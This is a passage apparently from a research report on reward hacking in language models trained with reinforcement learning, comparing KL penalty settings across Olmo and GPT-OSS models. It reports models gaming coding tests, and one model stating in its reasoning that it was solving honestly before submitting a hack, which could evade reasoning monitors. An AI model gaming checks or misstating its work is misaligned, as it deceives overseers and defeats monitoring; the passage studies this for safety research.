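All four models learned to hack at most of the penalty coefficients tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02). This is unsurprising because the penalty is small. After rescaling, the reward for passing is about 2 higher than for failing, which at β = 0.02 offsets the penalty for roughly 100 nats of divergence. The penalty would outweigh the reward only if a hack's prior probability were below about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is unlikely for models that had just read a description of the hacks.

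The penalty did change how some models hacked. With β at 0.02, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often wrote in its reasoning that it was solving the problem honestly, then submitted a hack. Without the penalty, it more often discussed the hack openly. This may be because a hack takes only a few unusual tokens, while a long discussion of cheating may depart from the original model at many points. If so, a KL penalty could make hacking harder to detect by monitoring a model's reasoning.

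Golechha and colleagues saw more misalignment without the penalty, and suggest that a model that hacks without discussing it may simply have memorized the trick. But the difference was not consistent, as the smaller Olmo model's overall misalignment score was 4.0% without the penalty (β = 0) and 4.3% with it (β = 0.02).

Setting the coefficient β to zero was not enough to produce hacking either. When the models learned about the loopholes only from synthetic documents, the researchers kept β at zero throughout. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

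*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently found that reward hacking increases misalignment, using its own open environment and four or five training runs per setting. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable so that using it is not disobedience, reduced the misalignment. Training in environments without the loopholes also reduced it.
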